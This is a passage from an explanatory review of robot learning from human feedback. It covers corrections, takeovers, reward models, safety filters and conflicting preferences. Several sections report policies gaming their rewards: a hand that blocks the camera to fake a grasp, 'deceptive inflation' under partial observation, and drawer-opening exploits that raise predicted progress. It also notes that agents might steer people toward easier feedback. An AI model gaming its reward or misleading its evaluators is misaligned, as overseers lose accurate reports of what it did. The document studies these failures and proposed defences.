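
Early corrections greatly improved learning from comparisons but hardly helped imitation. Imitating a mixture worked almost as well as PHIL, but learning from comparisons drawn from the same mixture failed badly, and it is unclear why.

Early corrections also taught cleaner movements. Policies that imitated corrections made without the preview performed 214 unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing off when nothing was wrong, in 120 successful attempts, while policies that imitated early corrections performed 21.

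PHIL may therefore get more from each correction, but the operator still has to watch the preview throughout. The experiments gave each method the same number of corrected attempts, which does not mean that each method required the same human effort.

### Late takeovers and changing standards

Many learning methods treat the moment of a takeover as precise. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GAINS* by showing two operators 100 videos of robot failures. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second, and for one, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

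Delays like these can cause the wrong actions to be marked as bad. If a robot takes 20 steps a second, a rule that marks the ten steps before a takeover as bad covers only half a second. If the operator reacts three seconds late, the rule misses the mistake altogether.

GAINS gives the robot a small penalty for the step before each human takeover and trains its critic to predict a range of possible results instead of an average. The robot then samples several actions and chooses the one whose predicted range has the best low end. On two physical tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, it reached over 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. On a simulated task of arranging boxes, removing this selection method caused an average of 28 more safety violations during training. The experiments didn't vary how late people stepped in, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from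 handling badly timed takeovers.

People's standards also change with the robot's skill. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes in matching holes. Participants thought the arm was learning from them, but it followed preset paths. Without corrections, it would have succeeded 75% of the time for half the participants and 25% for the others.

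People corrected 9.8% of the skilled arm's good attempts, but only 2.0% of the unskilled arm's. They also stepped in earlier with the skilled arm, unless its motion disguised where it was going. The researchers had expected people to trust the skilled arm and wait. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard, so takeovers may decline more slowly than mistakes.

The paper also concludes that people missed a larger share of the unskilled arm's failures (11.3%) than of the skilled arm's (2.8%). This is doubtful because those rates imply that about 26% of the unskilled arm's uncorrected attempts were failures, and about 1% of the skilled arm's, but the paper reports 4.1% and 7.1%. The figures are consistent if the two measures were swapped. People would then have missed 4.1% of the unskilled arm's failures and 7.1% of the skilled arm's, which reverses the conclusion.

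Some participants saw *legible* motion, in which the arm exaggerates its path so that observers can tell early where it is heading. Compared with ordinary efficient motion, it did not significantly change how often people missed a needed correction or made an unnecessary one. With the unskilled arm, it weakened the link between how hard people pushed and how accurate their corrections were. Each combination of skill and motion had only ten participants, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

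### Can the robot do without its supervisor?

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced HIL-SERL's operator with a few rules. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the position of the robot's hand with a single recorded demonstration. If the hand strays more than 2 cm away, the system moves it to a nearby point further along the recording. If the robot gets stuck near its target, the system returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The rules switch off after a successful attempt with fewer than ten interventions, so that the robot can improve on what it was shown.

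AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each of six tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector and hanging up a spoon. Training took 154 minutes in total, while HIL-SERL needed 237 minutes to reach the same success rate. But the starting positions didn't vary in this comparison, so a single demonstration was a much better guide than it would be if they did. A person also had to give the demonstration, choose two recovery points on it and label each attempt as a success or failure.

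Other researchers look for corrections in videos of people. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network on such videos to predict an action's result and another to estimate whether that result is closer to success. After a failed attempt, their system finds a similar moment in a successful attempt and uses it to generate alternative actions. It then uses the two networks to select the most promising alternative, and the robot's policy learns from it.

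Average success over seven physical tasks rose from 40% to 81% after two rounds of 20 attempts per task. To check the corrections, the researchers put the robot back into 30 situations where it had failed. It recovered in 19 of them with the highest-ranked action and in 1 with the lowest-ranked. The method works best when the robot has strayed only slightly from a successful path. It also produced training examples from 3 of 8 failures that no action could have fixed.

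People provided no corrections during those two rounds, but they gave 25 teleoperated demonstrations per task, reset the scene and labeled the outcomes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pools the attempts of 96 robots and also avoids new demonstrations and corrections. It still starts with a policy prepared for the task and requires the outcome of each attempt.

Vision-language models could take over judging outcomes, which RECAP also leaves to people. *RoboReward* (2026) tested a range of these models on recordings of real robots and found none that did well across tasks. The researchers then trained their own eight-billion-parameter model. A physical robot learned better from that model's rewards than from those of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but human rewards still worked best.

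Comparisons are no easier for small models. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a test in which models compared pairs of images from simulated tasks. On four of the tasks, at least 80% of the labels favoured the second image. Because the models saw each pair in both orders, the second image was the right answer only half the time, so at most about 70% of those labels could be correct. The labels were still better than guessing on most tasks and could speed up learning.

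People also have to make the scene easy for the model to judge. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) used simulated tasks chosen for their obvious visual results, such as an open drawer. It also made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view, which isn't possible with a real arm.

### People on call

Hoque and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox had people remotely help their robots or self-driving vehicles. Newer companies have similar arrangements. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence published accounts from two companies that use its π0.6 model.

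Ultra, which makes robots that pack online orders in warehouses, says one robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If autonomy means the share of time the robot worked without human help, people helped for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra's remote team steps in when the robot has trouble, and the company uses the recordings to train the next model. The figure comes from one shift that the company chose to show, so it may not be typical.

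Weave makes laundry-folding robots for homes, and its earlier models work in businesses, including a San Francisco laundromat. Remote specialists step in when a robot can't produce a presentable fold. Weave says that adding its own data to π0.6's pretraining halved the number of interventions per load.

These are company statements, not independent measurements. Neither company says how many robots each remote worker covers or whether the worker has to watch them continuously, so the figures don't show how many hours of work the robots save.

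Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes a wider range of uses, including a wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks with nobody in its cab, though it could still have a remote operator. Across the company's early collaborations, improving a robot still meant collecting demonstrations, training a model, testing it, and using its failures to decide what to demonstrate next.

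## How can learning from feedback go wrong?

The team that trained a simulated robot to do backflips also tried to teach a robot hand to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that people judged the robot from a single viewpoint, so the false grasp looked real to them.

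A robot can learn to do this without any intention to cheat, because reinforcement learning makes whatever behavior earns approval more likely, and blocking the camera's view is easier than closing fingers around an object. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

### When the person sees only part of the scene

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this kind of failure mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a person sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to choose whichever of two attempts has the higher expected reward under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the person had seen everything, so it trains the policy to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the person.

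Suppose the coffee arm's owner knows how long each path was but can't see the laptop on camera. With weights of (−1, −1), Path A's true score is −3 and Path B's is −1.5. The owner correctly assumes that Path B, the longer one, went round the laptop, and thinks there is a 10% chance that Path A spent 2 seconds over it. Path A then looks worth −1 − 0.1 × 2 = −1.2, so the owner prefers it. They would choose Path B only if they put that chance above 25%. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the policy looks better by making the person overestimate it more.

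A suspicious owner causes a different problem. Suppose a monitor hides part of Path B, and the owner thinks it's 60% likely that the cup spent 2 seconds over the laptop there. The owner now estimates Path B's score at −2.7, so they prefer a 2.5-metre route in full view, which scores −2.5. The robot learns to waste a metre of travel to reassure the owner, a problem called *overjustification*.

Lang and colleagues proved that if the policy that feedback scores highest is not truly the best, it must be overestimated more or underestimated less, on average, than a truly best policy that the feedback scores lower. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. A policy's apparent score minus its true score equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The feedback's favourite has a higher apparent score and a lower true score than the truly best policy,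 so this difference must be larger for the favourite.

One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the person could see and what they would believe about what they couldn't see. In four toy tests with a simulated person judging software installations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help distinguish two outcomes that always look identical to the person.

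For a robot, it's simpler to add a second camera or check the result by hand. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on using video models as rewards, supports this indirectly, since one of the three recurring causes of error it lists is unclear objects in incomplete views. The other two are missing brief events and giving credit when an object was merely close to its goal.

### Success that hides a new mistake

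Reward models can score far more attempts than a person can, but a robot can exploit their errors too. When general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini provided the reward in the *SOLE-R1* experiments, robots mainly failed by finding behaviour that raised the predicted progress without completing the task. *RoboReward* describes similar errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of clearly placed on it, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer successfully.

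A falling success rate would reveal many such exploits, but in *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found one that appeared while the success rate was rising. They trained a policy to open the middle of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos. In simulation, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

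The researchers then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 attempts per row:

| Reward used in simulated training | Opened the right drawer (%) | Opened the wrong drawer instead (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (initial policy) | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's completion record | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Before training, Robometer ranked successes above attempts that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. It looked more accurate across all failures, ranking successes higher 85% of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that barely opened anything.

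The formula for the penalty in language-model training explains why both outcomes became more common. Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Initially, successes made up 17% of attempts and scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer attempts made up 14% and scored 0.61, and the rest scored about 0.18. If every attempt had its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts to 23%, replacing attempts that did almost nothing. The formula only approximates the training that Luo and colleagues used, but it correctly predicts the direction of both changes.

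It also suggests a test to run before training. Engineers collect attempts from the initial policy, label the successes and the wrong-object failures, and calculate each group's average reward. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of the paper's main studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. In one cube-stacking task, the test predicted an increase in wrong-object failures, and the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements of the cubes, it predicted no increase, and the share fell from 18% to zero.

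The test needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run. But someone has to think of the failure before they can test for it. For example, a test for whether the robot chose the wrong drawer won't detect that it slammed the correct one.

Luo and colleagues address this by changing the images that the reward model scores. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, render the images again and rescore them with Robometer. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looks like one that did nothing. This worked without extra labels, as the last row of the table shows, but it requires training in a simulator.

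Another remedy is to train the reward model on failures. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) used Robometer and human labels of success to train a vision-language-action model (VLA) on a physical arm. Its success rate at stacking cups fell from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked at the start, so Robometer predicted about half of full progress before the robot moved.

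The researchers then adapted Robometer with five or ten examples per task, mostly failures. They tried four sources of examples, which were guiding the arm by hand, recording the policy's own attempts, videos of human hands, and simulation. All four raised average success over three tasks, from 40% with the original reward model to between 60% and 73%. Each method had only 20 test attempts per task, so the ranking of the sources is uncertain.

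More examples didn't always help. With 20 of the policy's own attempts per task, the reward model did worse than with no adaptation, perhaps because it also trained for longer. How the examples are used may matter too. Tian and colleagues found that adding failure videos to the prompt of a GPT-5-based reward model brought its rankings closer to people's. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues saw hardly any change when they tried something similar with GPT-4o.

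*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, proposes another test. After training, several reward models that weren't used to train the policy score the attempts that its own reward model accepted. If they reject many, the policy has probably learned to exploit its reward. But the models may share a flaw. In the drawer experiments, a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, so including it in this test wouldn't have helped.

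### Right answers for the wrong reason

A reward model can predict nearly all of a person's comparisons correctly and still have learned the wrong goal. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three simulated tasks. A computer generated 52,326 comparisons per task from a known reward function. The researchers trained a reward model on them, checked it on comparisons it hadn't seen, and used it to train a policy.

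| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons (%) | Policy's success with learned reward (%) | Policy's success with true reward (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10 | 83 |
| Feeding a person | 97.6 | 60 | 99 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1 | 97 |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun quickly. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth towards the back of the head. The learned rewards scored these policies above the successful ones, so the problem wasn't that reinforcement learning had failed to maximise the reward.

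Suppose that in the coffee task the arm always approaches the coaster from the left, and its attempts end 30, 20, 10 or 0 cm short. The true reward is higher the closer the cup is to the coaster, but a reward model could learn that further right is always better. Both rules rank every pair of attempts the same way, so the model gets every comparison right, including new ones between attempts of the same kind. Reinforcement learning then trains the arm to maximize the learned reward, and the arm pushes the cup past the coaster and off the desk. The feeding reward made essentially this mistake, because nearly all the training attempts approached the mouth from the front.

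Optimisation thus moves the policy to exactly the places where nobody has tested the reward model. Tien and colleagues found several conditions that make this worse:

- **Irrelevant measurements.** Fast joint movement happened to go with slightly higher rewards in the reaching data, so the reward model favoured spinning. Removing irrelevant measurements greatly improved the policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the mistake involved a relevant one, the spoon's position.
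- **Missing measurements.** When the feeding reward model had no information about the food, the policy's success fell from 97% to 4%. The spoon reached the mouth, but the food had already fallen off.
- **Careless answers.** When the simulated person made random mistakes in about 3% of comparisons, accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high but the policies became much worse.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate for feeding from 6% to 60%. More comparisons didn't help much with scratching. The scratching policy improved greatly only when the researchers added a measurement of whether the robot had scratched successfully. This supports teaching a robot missing features directly, as FERL does.

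Two plausible remedies failed. The researchers penalised the policy for straying from the reward model's training data, but it exploited errors in the penalty too. They also collected fresh comparisons on the current policy, adding ten new attempts in each of 50 rounds. The reward model remained accurate on unseen comparisons, but the policy still performed poorly.

That second result is surprising because fresh feedback had prevented similar failures for Christiano and colleagues. Fresh feedback also helped in newer experiments on physical robots in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their reward model estimates the probability that an attempt will succeed. It works backwards from the final success or failure label, much as HIL-SERL's critic does.

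The reward at each step is this probability minus 1. Without the subtraction, a robot could get more reward by taking longer, like the arm that steps back and forth to collect praise. A method called RLER retrains the reward model on the policy's latest attempts as the policy improves. Success rates rose by 20% to 26% over the initial policies. In unfamiliar conditions, RLER did 15% to 20% better than training with a fixed reward model.

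These results don't show when fresh feedback is enough. Tien and colleagues call their test preliminary, and they added the new comparisons to a large collection of old ones, which may have diluted the effect of the new ones. Wu and colleagues used labels of whether the real task had succeeded, which are harder to satisfy by accident.

### Practising next to people

A physical robot can injure someone before anyone has time to object, a risk that simulation avoids. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* argues that this makes the number of practice attempts an ethical matter when each one involves contact with a person.

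Contact also makes small errors more dangerous. If a surface pushes back with 10 newtons for each millimetre the robot presses into it, a positioning error of 1 cm adds 100 newtons of force. In free space, the same error might not matter. A policy that copies demonstrations can therefore suddenly go from harmless to dangerous when the robot touches something.

A gain in something else, such as speed, can outweigh a low learned reward, so safer systems put a fixed limit between the policy and the motors. The limit can be a cap on force or speed, or a *safety filter* that checks each proposed movement and replaces any that break a rule. It stays the same even when feedback changes what the policy proposes.

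Many filters use a *barrier function*, which measures how much safety margin is left. Suppose the arm must stay at least 5 cm from a person's hand and is now 20 cm away, which leaves a margin of 15 cm. A typical rule might let the arm use at most 20% of the remaining margin per step. The margin can shrink to 12 cm, then 9.6 cm, but it never reaches zero.

That guarantee assumes the robot measures the distance correctly, the arm moves as commanded, and the person's movement stays within known bounds. For example, when the margin is 3 cm, the rule allows the arm to move 0.6 cm closer. If the person moves their hand 4 cm towards the arm in the same step, the arm ends up too close even though it obeyed the rule.

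Wan and colleagues also describe filters that work from camera images. A learned model predicts the result of each action, and the filter blocks any action that would make a failure unavoidable. These filters can cover hazards that are hard to express as a distance, such as a spill, but they are only as reliable as the model's predictions.

Uncertainty estimates can help here. Wan and colleagues cite a small neural network by Ward and colleagues that flags possible failures when its predictions become uncertain. It does not need examples of failures. On recordings of a two-armed robot handling cables, its failure detection rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than that of the next-best learned method.

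*Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a safety margin. If a robot's estimates of its distance from a person were off by no more than 4 cm in 95% of test runs, keeping an extra 4 cm away should cover the error in roughly 95% of later runs. This holds only if later runs resemble the test runs. Training changes the policy, and people change how they move as they get used to the robot, so an old margin may no longer be large enough. Engineers can measure the errors again after each update, but this requires more test runs.

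The survey warns that combining methods may add less protection than it seems to. If a person starts moving differently, the policy's training data and the safety filter's margins can both become outdated at once. Barrier-based filters are already in use, but the survey finds that learned policies with formal proofs of stability are not.

Task success can't replace any of these checks. Wan and colleagues report that policies that complete more tasks are not safer, a result that holds consistently across benchmarks that measure safety separately.

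### Whose preferences?

Suppose two people share the coffee arm. The laptop's owner chooses Path B over Path A 82% of the time, and a colleague who only wants short paths chooses B 38% of the time. If they answer equally often and the robot pools their answers, 60% of the answers favor B, and the robot learns a mild preference for B that matches neither person's. If the colleague answers three times as often, only 49% favor B, so the robot switches to Path A and starts carrying coffee over the laptop.

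The simplest remedy is to record who gave each answer and learn a separate reward for each person, as the exoskeleton experiments successfully did for each wearer. Meta-learning can reduce the number of comparisons needed for each new reward. Freeform Preference Learning might let one policy serve several people, but its tests varied the requests rather than the users.

Learning a separate reward for each person doesn't resolve a conflict when one movement affects both people. Someone still has to decide whether the laptop's owner can veto the movement, and counting how many comparisons favor each option can't settle that.

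A person's wishes can also change. Suppose the owner has chosen B over A ten times and then buys a waterproof laptop. Under the two hypotheses from the comparison example, the owner would have to choose A seven times before the robot assigned a higher probability to the laptop not mattering. If each new answer reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 30%, two choices of A would be enough. But the robot would be easier to mislead, since one accidental choice of A would cut its confidence that the laptop matters from 92% to 63%.

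A person who changes *because of* the robot is harder to deal with. If the arm takes every detour unbearably slowly, its owner may start accepting the shortcut, and the reward model will record this as a preference. Kaufmann and colleagues cite concerns that an agent could have an incentive to steer people towards feedback that is easier to satisfy. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* considers this mutual adaptation a more serious obstacle than the cost of labels, and says that none of the work it covers addresses the problem.

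Careless and malicious feedback also have different effects. If 30% of the answers to "A or B?" are random and the rest come from the laptop's owner, B still wins 72% of the time. But if 40% come from someone who always picks A to cause damage, B wins only 49% of the time. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for 10% random answers helps with accidental mistakes, but not with someone who lies consistently. Checking who gives feedback would help, as would a fixed rule against carrying open cups over electronics, because false answers couldn't change it.
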